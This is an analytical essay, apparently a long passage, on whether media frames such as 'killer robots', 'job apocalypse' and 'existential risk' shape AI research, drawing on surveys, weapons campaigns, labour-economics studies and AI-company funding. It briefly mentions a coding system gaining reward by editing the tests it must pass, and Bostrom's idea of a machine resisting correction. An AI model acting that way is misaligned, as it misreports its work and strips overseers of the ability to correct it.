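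Later experiments support this. *Algorithmic Aversion?* gave 999 Americans one of five versions of a story in which a commander on a UN-mandated mission can send either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Most people's aversion to the autonomous one was substantial. But when the story gave it even a slightly lower risk of hitting the wrong target, support for using it rose quickly. Adding that military officers would take responsibility for civilian deaths had no detectable effect. A follow-up in the US, Brazil, Germany and China found that people in all four countries responded to the risk of error in similar ways, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*

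The frame also covers only a small part of military AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses, from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous killing. Fully autonomous killing had the least support in every country. But people who rejected it on principle were not generally less favourable to the other uses, and the best predictor of support for military AI was believing that AI in general is beneficial. Someone who opposes killer robots may not object to software that recommends targets to an officer, which is much closer to what armies use today.

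### Boycotts, pledges and Project Maven

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a research centre on AI and defence with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. That April, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organised a boycott by more than 50 AI researchers from around the world. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or collaborate with it until it assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Within days KAIST's president replied that the university had no intention of developing "killer robots", and the researchers called off the boycott.

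The boycott threat worked quickly because the demand was easy to meet. The organisers did not insist that KAIST close the centre, and the university said it had never planned to build autonomous weapons. The boycott produced a public commitment, but it's hard to say whether any project changed as a result. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute published a pledge in which thousands of researchers and more than a hundred organisations, including Google DeepMind, promised not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

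In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's existing work on Project Maven, a US defence department project (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Maven used image recognition to help analysts go through drone footage. It did not choose targets and fire at them, so it wasn't a killer robot in either sense, and the protest shows that employees' objections extended well beyond the weapons in the headlines. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

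For several years, the petition changed what Google's engineers worked on, but Project Maven continued with other contractors. Google dropped the weapons promise from its principles in February 2025.

### What 524 researchers said they would do

A petition doesn't show how many people agreed without signing or would have gone further. In September and October 2019, a year after the Google protest, Zhang and colleagues wrote to 3,030 people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered. Each respondent was shown two of three military uses of AI, chosen at random, and rated whether researchers in their country should work on each, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The team then asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation took up such work.

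| Military use | Average rating | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | Under 1% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 3.5% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 7.5% |

Among researchers who opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid such work themselves and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Among all researchers who answered the question, 31% said they would resign or threaten to and 25% said they would speak out publicly, in the media or online.

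These are large numbers, but they describe intentions. Because each person saw two of the three uses, only about 350 people answered the weapons question, and the 31% is roughly 110 people. Zhang and colleagues found that university researchers were more likely to respond than others, so the sample probably includes too few people who work on products. Few university scientists expect their department to start building autonomous weapons, so it is easy for them to say they would quit. "Resign or threaten to resign" also groups people who would quit with people who would only threaten to.

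Researchers in the same survey rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 problems carefully over the next ten years. They gave most of the problems similar scores, but autonomous weapons did not make the top five, which included criminal justice bias and the safety of self-driving cars. Few researchers name military uses when asked an open question about their main worry. They can feel strongly that nobody should build killer robots without considering them the field's most important problem. These results would be expected if the phrase "killer robots" had given researchers a clear line not to cross but hadn't changed their research agenda.

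### What the refusals produced

The letters, the pledge and the KAIST boycott all asked people not to do certain work. A researcher who keeps such a promise continues her existing work, so counting papers won't reveal any difference.

Most of the research the debate stimulated seems to have been in law, ethics and political science, including the opinion experiments above. Much of it tries to define meaningful human control. Jungherr and colleagues summarise this as requiring that a person can understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong and be answerable for the result. Each requirement could become an engineering problem. For example, if a drone gives its operator two seconds to veto a strike, someone has to find out whether that is long enough to judge what the camera shows.

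Engineers were studying related problems long before the campaign. Research on how people come to trust automated systems too much dates to at least the 1990s. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, did the best-known technical work on armed robots that obey the laws of war and published his case for them in 2010. He opposed the campaign and accused it of relying on "pathos" and "hype". The "killer robots" frame did not prompt either line of work, though it may have helped later researchers win funding for similar projects.

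The campaign got governments to discuss autonomous weapons within about a year of its launch, and UN talks have continued since. But *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports that a growing split between governments has prevented any substantive progress, and in 2026 the US made clear that it would reject a global ban.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which had a contract with the US defence department, let the department use its Claude models for national security but not for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused them on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion.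 The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one, made under a different law, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

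The dispute makes the 2019 survey answers look less hypothetical. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If the ruling stands, an engineer who wants her company to turn down weapons work will have to argue for a much more expensive decision than Google's employees did in 2018.

Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons is that AI is not yet reliable enough to use in them safely. Arguments about error rates like this one moved people most in the drone experiments, but this objection could weaken as the systems improve. Someone who believes that a machine should never decide who dies would object even to a perfectly reliable weapon. Anthropic's position gives engineers more to do than this moral objection does, because it requires measuring reliability.

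The campaign's preferred phrase, human control, has become common in diplomacy. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Such wording could mean anything from a person approving every strike to a general approving a system once a year.

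### When the machines turn on people

"Killer robots" can also mean machines that attack their makers, and editors often illustrate stories about alignment with pictures of them. Many researchers find this tiresome. *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), a post on the robotics community site Robohub, says AI researchers will readily tell you that friends or colleagues have "plagued" them with the idea. In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

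Images of killer robots could plausibly lead researchers to dismiss alignment problems. For example, a coding system can earn its reward by editing the tests it is supposed to pass. This fault involves no robot or malice, and a programmer can reproduce it on a laptop. But if a newspaper illustrates a story about it with a red-eyed android, an engineer may conclude that the problem is fictional and stop reading before the story explains it.

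But a remark like Ng's can't show that this happens. Perhaps pictures of androids made him sceptical, or perhaps he was already sceptical and the androids were an easy target. The 2019 survey gives some support to each explanation. Researchers rated "value alignment", meaning AI that is safe, trustworthy and in line with human values, as significantly less important than the American public did. Yet 68% wanted AI safety to have higher priority, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016, although Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition. The new definition covered making systems robust and better at following their operators' intentions, and didn't mention machines taking over, so a researcher could find the pictures ridiculous and still want this kind of safety to have higher priority.

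The opposing view is that the image drew attention to an obscure problem, and that this justified some embarrassment. The weapons campaign is the best example. Carpenter found that the label had little effect on public opinion but thought it had influenced the media, as campaigners intended. At least one practitioner accepted the label despite disliking it. Ryan Gariepy, chief technology officer of the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics, told Nextgov that the phrase was "a little bit sensationalist" and not very specific, but that he would use it if society needed it to deal with the issue. Clearpath publicly backed the campaign, even though its customers included the Canadian and US militaries.

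Autonomous weapons are only partly comparable to alignment. They are physical machines that kill people, so a picture of an armed robot exaggerates the real thing. The same picture above a story about alignment shows something different from what most alignment researchers study, and it may draw attention to robotics or arms control instead. Researchers may also react differently from the public. In Young and Carpenter's study, science fiction seemed to affect only its keenest viewers, and AI laboratories probably employ more of them than most workplaces do. For these viewers, such a picture might make the danger more vivid instead of less credible.

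Young and Carpenter's approach would work well for this question. Researchers could read the same article about an alignment failure, half of them with a picture of an android at the top and half with a screenshot of the code, and then say how much work the problem deserves.

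## "Job apocalypse" and research on AI and work

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. This gave stories about a job apocalypse a number, which stories about killer robots rarely have. Newspapers repeated the figure for years, and economists wrote many papers in reply. The response is a good place to look for evidence of whether media coverage changes what researchers study, although most of the researchers who responded were labour economists rather than AI practitioners.

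### What the 47% measured

Frey and Osborne started from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. With machine-learning researchers at an Oxford workshop, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They gave 37 of the 70 a 1.

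They then took nine O*NET scores for abilities they expected machines to lack for some time, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They fitted a statistical model of how these scores related to the labels of the 70 occupations, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 made up 47% of US employment.

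The cut-off matters a lot. In an occupation with a million workers, all of them count as high risk if the occupation scores 0.71, and none do if it scores 0.69.

Frey and Osborne checked the model by fitting it to half of the labelled occupations and predicting the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the model ranked the one labelled 1 higher about 89% of the time. But this shows only that the model could reproduce the workshop's opinions, which nobody could check in 2013.

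Frey and Osborne estimated what technology could do over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, regulation and public resistance, and wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." But they also wrote, less carefully, that machines were likely to replace the high-probability occupations "relatively soon".

### How the press reported it

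*Behind those headlines* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) traces most headlines about robots taking half of all jobs to this one study, and says they almost entirely lost the difference between what machines could do and what would happen. The article appeared on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, which had itself run the headline "Machines on the march threaten almost half of modern jobs". LSE's *Are the robots about to take all the jobs* calls the 47% the "killer fact" of the debate and says that politicians, business leaders and respected economic institutions repeated the message.

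Sceptics misread the number too. ITIF (2022), an American technology think tank, mocked it as a failed prediction of job losses. Frey and Osborne had not predicted a specific number of job losses, and only nine years of their "decade or two" had passed.

Most coverage was not necessarily gloomy, even though the number became famous. Media Cloud's *How the US Media Covers the Future of Work* gathered 30,167 stories from 2018 and found that most of the stories with the most links from other outlets stressed automation, robots and their effect on jobs. But *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, a study of *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 1985 to 2020, found that work was a main topic in articles about AI and automation, and that the coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic.

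### From 47% to 9%

Frey and Osborne assumed that everyone in an occupation does the same work. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) dropped this assumption. It used an international survey in which workers report their own tasks, and matched Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to the American respondents. It then estimated how the probability varied with workers' tasks, education and other characteristics, and recalculated it for each worker. Only 9% of American workers still had a probability above 70%. The average share across 21 countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

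Bookkeeping clerks show where the difference comes from. Frey and Osborne put the occupation's probability of automation at 98%, but only 24% of these clerks can do their job without group work or face-to-face contact, which are hard to automate. For shop assistants, the probability was 92%, but only 4% can do their job without either.

The 9% estimate also has problems. Arntz and colleagues began with Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so any errors from the Oxford workshop carry over into their result. Their method also moved most workers from the extremes towards the middle of the scale. A bookkeeper whose probability falls from 98% to 65% leaves the high-risk group, even though machines will probably still be able to do her job according to the estimate. A good part of the drop from 47% to 9% may therefore come from workers' probabilities falling below an arbitrary threshold. Frey also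 argued in the New Statesman (2020) that the team had not published enough data to prove that differences between workers explain the gap.

Like Frey and Osborne, Arntz and colleagues warn against reading their figure as a forecast, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates some jobs.

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, tested whether the original Oxford probabilities helped explain changes in US employment by occupation from 2013 to 2018. The probabilities added nothing to a simpler method economists already had, which sorts jobs by how routine they are. Employment in personal care, which the Oxford model had rated high risk, nearly doubled.

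Coelli and Borland also doubted that machine-learning researchers knew enough about other people's jobs. The workshop had labelled accountants as fully automatable, although accountants interpret records and interview staff. This example is now weaker, since current AI models can interpret financial records, but five years of employment data were still a fair test of the model over that period. They also suspect that technologists tend to overrate the effects of technology. If so, some of the alarm in the headlines originated in practitioners' opinions.

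### Did the headlines bring economists in?

"The Future of Employment", which estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, had more than 4,100 citations by August 2019. Other researchers applied its probabilities to Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and many other countries. One team estimated 35% for Finland, and another estimated 59% for Germany.

Public alarm, and not just the paper, seems to have encouraged this work. The head of the OECD's employment directorate commissioned the study by Arntz and colleagues, which opens with the public's fear of a jobless future. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*, by the labour economist Autor, took up what he described as a "resurgence of automation anxiety". Coelli and Borland's title suggests that they wanted to know how far to believe a number that was influencing policy.

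None of this shows that the headlines caused the research. Economists could have read Frey and Osborne's paper without the press coverage, and its table of probabilities was easy to reuse, since anyone with a country's employment figures could produce a national estimate. Research on computers and routine work was also at least ten years old by then. Subaveerapandiyan and Shimray (2024), in *The Evolution of Job Displacement in the Age of AI and Automation*, found 225 papers on the subject from 1984 to 2024 and reported that output rose markedly during important technological advances. That pattern would appear if the technology had prompted both the coverage and the research.

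The coverage most likely had a narrower effect. It seems to have influenced economists' decision to estimate what share of jobs machines could take, and it probably made sponsors more eager to fund those estimates.

### What experts and the public expect

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* shows that experts and the public have different expectations about AI's effect on jobs, which suggests that coverage of a job apocalypse has not affected both groups equally. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, between August and October.

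| Opinion | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI causing job loss | 56% | 25% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |

Experts are less gloomy than the public about jobs in general but much gloomier about truck drivers' jobs, perhaps because they know more about self-driving vehicles. They seem to rely on their knowledge of particular technologies rather than on a general story about machines and work, which fits the idea that news influences people less on subjects they know well.

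Other explanations are possible. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and people who expect to gain from a technology may be more optimistic about its effects on others. The experts who answered may not represent the field, and Pew couldn't weight their answers because nobody knows the field's exact make-up. The gap also doesn't rule out media influence, since the news could have raised both groups' concern from different starting points.

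The experts' answers don't necessarily contradict those of the 2013 workshop, which labelled more than half of its occupations as fully automatable, because the workshop judged what machines could do, while Pew asked what would happen to jobs. Someone can believe that AI could do an accountant's work and still expect there to be plenty of accountants. Researchers are less concerned about jobs, but the effect on jobs was still the main worry in 7.1% of answers to the UCL survey.

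### Warnings from inside the industry

Pew's surveys came before the most widely reported warnings. On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Axios called this "a white-collar bloodbath" in its headline. Fortune published its own story the same morning, with the 50% figure in the headline.

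Both numbers came from people who work on AI, but the new one was an executive's judgement, while the 47% came from a calculation that other researchers could examine.

*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts how Amodei's message has since moved back and forth. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

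The following month, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June. Workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude had done no worse than others. But he found that hiring had softened for young workers in the most exposed jobs, the group Amodei had warned about. McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

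One of the company's own economists therefore publicly contradicted the most famous version of its chief executive's warning. This is some evidence that the company's researchers do not simply base their work on the headline.

### Economists at AI companies

AI companies' research on work has grown quickly since those warnings, but it began before them. OpenAI already had an economic research team in 2024. Anthropic announced its Economic Futures Program in June 2025, a month after the Axios interview, and one of the program's aims was to expand the Anthropic Economic Index, an existing dataset on how people use Claude for work.

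Anthropic initially planned for the programme to award 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each, or at most $2.5 million in total, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*. A year later the company committed $200 million, 80 times that maximum. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says that most projects will get $5–30 million and none less than $1 million. It invites universities and non-profits to run large trials of retraining, income support, guaranteed jobs and ways of giving workers a share in the profits from AI.

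Coverage of the warnings could have encouraged this expansion, because a company whose chief executive predicts mass unemployment will face questions about what it is doing to help. But the warnings and the money both came from Anthropic, and may simply reflect what its leaders believe. Anthropic also grew rapidly over that year and could afford to spend more in general.

Alarm about jobs may also discourage companies from publishing research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative economic findings, such as data on jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, described in a farewell message the tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's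 *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

Critics had expected this. DeVaan, who has studied the donations of the ultra-rich, told Fortune (2026) that "the fox can't guard the henhouse" and that governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. Anyone who wants to know how AI affects work has good reason to use company data, which nobody else has, but also to ask which results the company held back.

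### Did this take anything from alignment?

Most of the labour research positions seem to be new, and the people in them would probably not otherwise have worked on alignment, since an economist who studies wages can't easily switch to studying the internals of a language model. Anton Korinek joined Anthropic on leave from an economics professorship at the University of Virginia, and OpenAI brings in academic economists part-time as "Economists in Residence".

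The Anthropic Institute, launched in spring 2026, is a less clear case. The Decoder reports that it began with around 30 people from three existing teams. One studies AI's effects on the economy, one studies how people use AI, and the third, the Frontier Red Team, tests the limits of what models can do, including whether they can do dangerous things. The red team's members kept their jobs and Anthropic said it was expanding all three teams, so this looks like a reorganisation. But the red team now shares a leader with the economists, and that leader will have to choose between them when money or attention is short.

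The closest case to a loss for safety work was at OpenAI, which disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team had worked on preparing for highly capable AI. According to Fortune (2024), its economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest of its staff went to other teams. However, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had already left by that August, amid arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side. Nothing in Fortune's account suggests that fear about jobs caused the cut, which came seven months before the "bloodbath" headlines.

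At least one person, Cunningham, has moved the other way, from OpenAI's economics team to METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI models threaten public safety.

It is harder to say where the money would otherwise have gone. The $200 million might have paid for alignment research or more computing power, or gone unspent. To find out, outsiders would need Anthropic's safety budget before and after the fund, as a share of its total spending.

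### Fewer computing students

Fear about jobs may have a larger effect on people who haven't yet entered the field. Fewer students in the US are taking computing degrees, and press coverage has linked the drop to fears that AI will take their jobs.

Enrolment figures don't record why students chose their degrees. Students may have avoided computing because of headlines, but they may also have seen older friends fail to find programming work, which would have put them off even without any news coverage. Some may have chosen newer degrees in AI or data science instead.

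If the headlines did contribute, they could shrink the supply of AI researchers, including alignment researchers, without changing any researcher's priorities. A fall in undergraduate numbers would take years to affect that supply, since a student who chose another subject in 2026 would not otherwise have finished a doctorate until the mid-2030s. A fall in graduate student numbers would affect it sooner. But many computing students want software jobs rather than research careers, so research may lose a smaller share of its recruits than computing departments lose of their students.

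### Should safety advocates talk about jobs?

Some people who worry that AI could cause human extinction think the public's fear of losing jobs could help their cause. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues argue that AI safety campaigners should stop leading with extinction and talk about jobs, children and mental health. They write that people avoid thinking about death, tend to underestimate exponential growth, and have never experienced anything like an AI takeover.

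An October 2025 survey tested the idea on 1,063 Americans, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. People saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and ranked fourth even among 18–24-year-olds, the group with which it did best.

The test measures which messages people prefer in a survey, and picking a message takes less effort than writing to a politician. The team's own focus groups weaken the case for messages about jobs in particular. Participants cared a lot about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

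Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws against everyday harms will also help with catastrophic ones. Their main example is the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Anger about these deaths could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would help regulators deal with more dangerous systems. They admit that a campaign might produce only shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

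One objection is that campaigners who talk about one problem will get a solution only to that problem. This is a much stronger objection for jobs than for chatbots and children. Jobs scored highest in the test, but the remedies for job loss are the least likely to help with alignment. A law that requires companies to test chatbots for harm creates testers, some of whom could go on to test for deception or loss of control. The usual remedies for unemployment are retraining, wage insurance and income support. All five priorities of Anthropic's fund concern work, income and public services, and none would make an AI system more likely to do what its developers intend.

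The fund's agenda includes research on taxing computing power or the output of AI models. Such a tax could pay for support for displaced workers, and if it were high enough to slow AI development, it would also give alignment researchers more time. But a government that wanted the revenue would have a reason to keep the AI industry growing.

A second difficulty is recruitment. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people in the AI safety community, themselves included, were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and suggest that such people are unusual. Warnings of extinction that fail with most voters may still motivate the few who go on to do the research, and a campaign that dropped those warnings to win over the public would stop reaching them.

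## "Existential risk" and researchers' interest in alignment

Existential risk is the closest of the three frames to alignment research, so if headlines send researchers into alignment, the effect should be easiest to find here. The risk of human extinction from AI was big news in 2014–15 and again in 2023. After the first episode, Elon Musk paid for research, and there is a record of who received the money and what they planned to do with it. AI researchers answered nearly identical questions before and after the second, in two waves of AI Impacts' survey.

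### From *Superintelligence* to the first grants

In the summer of 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue badly specified goals and resist correction. That August, Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) complained that the media focused "relentlessly" on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, and pointed readers to AI researchers' views instead.

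Krakovna was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which also handled the money. In January 2015 the Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included leaders of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. Musk, who had attended the conference, then gave $10 million, most of it for technical research, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015).

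*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Musk's reason for funding the research: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk credited practitioners rather than the press, but their statements can't be his only reason, because he had been warning the public for months and was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre. His worry came first, at least partly from a book, and the researchers' letter probably convinced him that scientists would do the work if somebody paid for it.

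Nearly 300 teams applied and the Institute chose 37. It set aside about $6 million of Musk's gift for them, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000. That averages about $190,000 per team for up to three years, enough for roughly one junior researcher each. The largest grant was about $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). It went to a new Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy, so it didn't pay for technical work.

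The winners studied a much broader range of subjects than the headlines covered. Three teams, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, worked on systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit devoted to alignment, studied how to keep superintelligent systems in line with human values. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems to explain their decisions to people. The programme also paid Michael Webb of Stanford to study AI's economic effects and Heather Roff to study "meaningful human control" of weapons. Fear of superintelligence had prompted the funding, but Kumar's list mentions superintelligence only in describing Fallenstein's project.

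Thomas Dietterich, the critic who later declined to take the AI Impacts survey, also won a grant, for methods that let a learning system notice when it faces a situation it can't handle. He said the work departed from traditional research, which had dealt with uncertainties that designers could list in advance. Dietterich's case suggests that a researcher can take up safety work, and consider it new and important, without accepting the existential risk frame.

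GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* called the programme an important step for a "nascent" field. In a field that small, 37 grants could make a visible difference. The number of applicants is weaker evidence of interest, since scientists apply for available funding and can describe existing work in the funder's terms. It would help to know how many of the roughly 260 unsuccessful teams studied the subject without a grant.

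### Using the attention, rejecting the story

The Institute announced the grants the week *Terminator Genisys* opened in cinemas. Its president, Max Tegmark, said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it distracted people from the real issues, but reporters used it anyway. Engadget described the aim as keeping AIs off "Skynet's path". The headline of Business Insider's *These are the research projects Elon Musk is funding* ends with a promise that AI won't "turn out evil". Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* includes Tegmark's objection to that kind of story below its headline. Fortune (2015) was more careful and told readers that the disasters Musk had in mind weren't the usual Hollywood ones.

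Researchers often agreed about how to respond to AI risk even when they disagreed about how serious it was. Krakovna summarises a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who compared prominent scientists worried about AI with prominent sceptics. Alexander wrote that both groups wanted "a couple of bright people" to start working on the problem, and that neither wanted panic or a ban on AI research. He chose the worried scientists because they had expressed their concern publicly, so his list doesn't show how common the worry was. But the agreement he described helps explain the signatures on the January letter, since a scientist who found the headlines silly could still endorse "robust and beneficial" AI without believing that AI would kill anyone.

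The 2014–15 coverage therefore coincided with new money and a new research programme, but the best-documented links between them are a book, a conference and one wealthy donor. It is harder to say whether the coverage also changed what ordinary AI researchers thought, because AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, after the surge had ended.

### The letters and institutes of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind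 and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The TIME cover about the end of humanity followed within days.

In April, between the two letters, Britain announced a taskforce on large AI models, intended at first as much to build up national capability as to make the technology safe. By November it had become the AI Safety Institute, set up to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and the US had announced its own institute. The extinction headlines came between these announcements and may have changed ministers' view of the taskforce's purpose. But the prime minister also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that May, so he could hear their fears directly rather than through the press.

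Whatever the cause, the AI safety institutes gave researchers a new kind of employer, which could change what they work on even if nobody's opinion changed. The institutes' purpose depends on politics, though. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasize crime and national security.

### Before and after 2023

AI Impacts surveyed researchers between June and August 2022, before ChatGPT and both letters, and again in October 2023. Grace and colleagues compare the two waves with the 2016 one:

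| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Researchers who gave that outcome at least 10% | not reported | 48% | 38% |
| Median chance of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Researchers who wanted society to prioritise safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Number who answered the safety research question | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |
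| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Researchers' median estimate of the chance of disaster did not change between 2016 and 2023. The share who wanted more safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement. It rose by only two points the following year, when the most famous people in the field were warning of extinction. AI Impacts reports the same pattern for those who wanted "much more" safety research, who made up about a third of researchers in both 2022 and 2023, over twice the 2016 share.

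The rise may have been complete by 2019. In Zhang and colleagues' survey that year, 68% of respondents already wanted AI safety to have higher priority. They defined safety differently, so the match with the 2022 result may be partly coincidence. If it isn't, most researchers came to support safety research between 2016 and 2019, when newspapers were writing a great deal about deepfakes and biased software.

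Those stories could explain the rise just as well as fear of extinction could. AI Impacts defined safety research as any AI research mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI systems, so a researcher angry about biased hiring software had good reason to answer "more". The 70% figure measures support for safety research in this broad sense, and the share for alignment alone could be much lower.

Another survey question, closer to alignment, summarized Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system will carry out a request to the letter, even when the person making it meant something else. Researchers rated this problem as more important, more urgent and harder in 2022 than in 2016, and the 2023 answers were similar to those from 2022. In 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Yet researchers in general didn't think it was more valuable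 to work on now than other problems in AI.

Researchers' forecast of when machines will beat people at every task did change sharply between 2022 and 2023. It had moved by one year in the six years before 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months. Judging by the subtitle of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 survey, forecasts kept moving earlier.

ChatGPT was a huge news story, so press coverage may have influenced the forecasts. But AI researchers could try the new models themselves, and most knew enough to judge what was surprising. They probably changed their minds about the pace of AI progress because they saw that progress firsthand, and the extinction coverage probably did little to change their views on AI's long-term outcome.

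More than half of the 2023 respondents (55%) also thought that other people's concern about AI's future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, compared with 59% in 2022. Seven months after the pause letter, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, but 39% chose faster progress.

### What the samples could hide

AI Impacts surveyed different people each time, so its flat figures could hide changes of opinion in opposite directions. Suppose that in 2023 Hinton's warnings persuaded one researcher in ten to want more safety research, while the Terminator pictures made another one in ten want less out of annoyance. The total wouldn't change, and the coverage would appear to have had no effect. Someone would have to survey the same researchers twice to rule this out.

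The two-point rise is also uncertain. Only 263 people answered the safety question in 2022, and with samples of these sizes the true change could be anything from a fall of about four points to a rise of about eight. The increase since 2016 is far too large to be chance, but the field grew enormously in those six years, and many of the 2022 respondents can't have been publishing in 2016. Perhaps few researchers changed their minds, and the newcomers already held different views.

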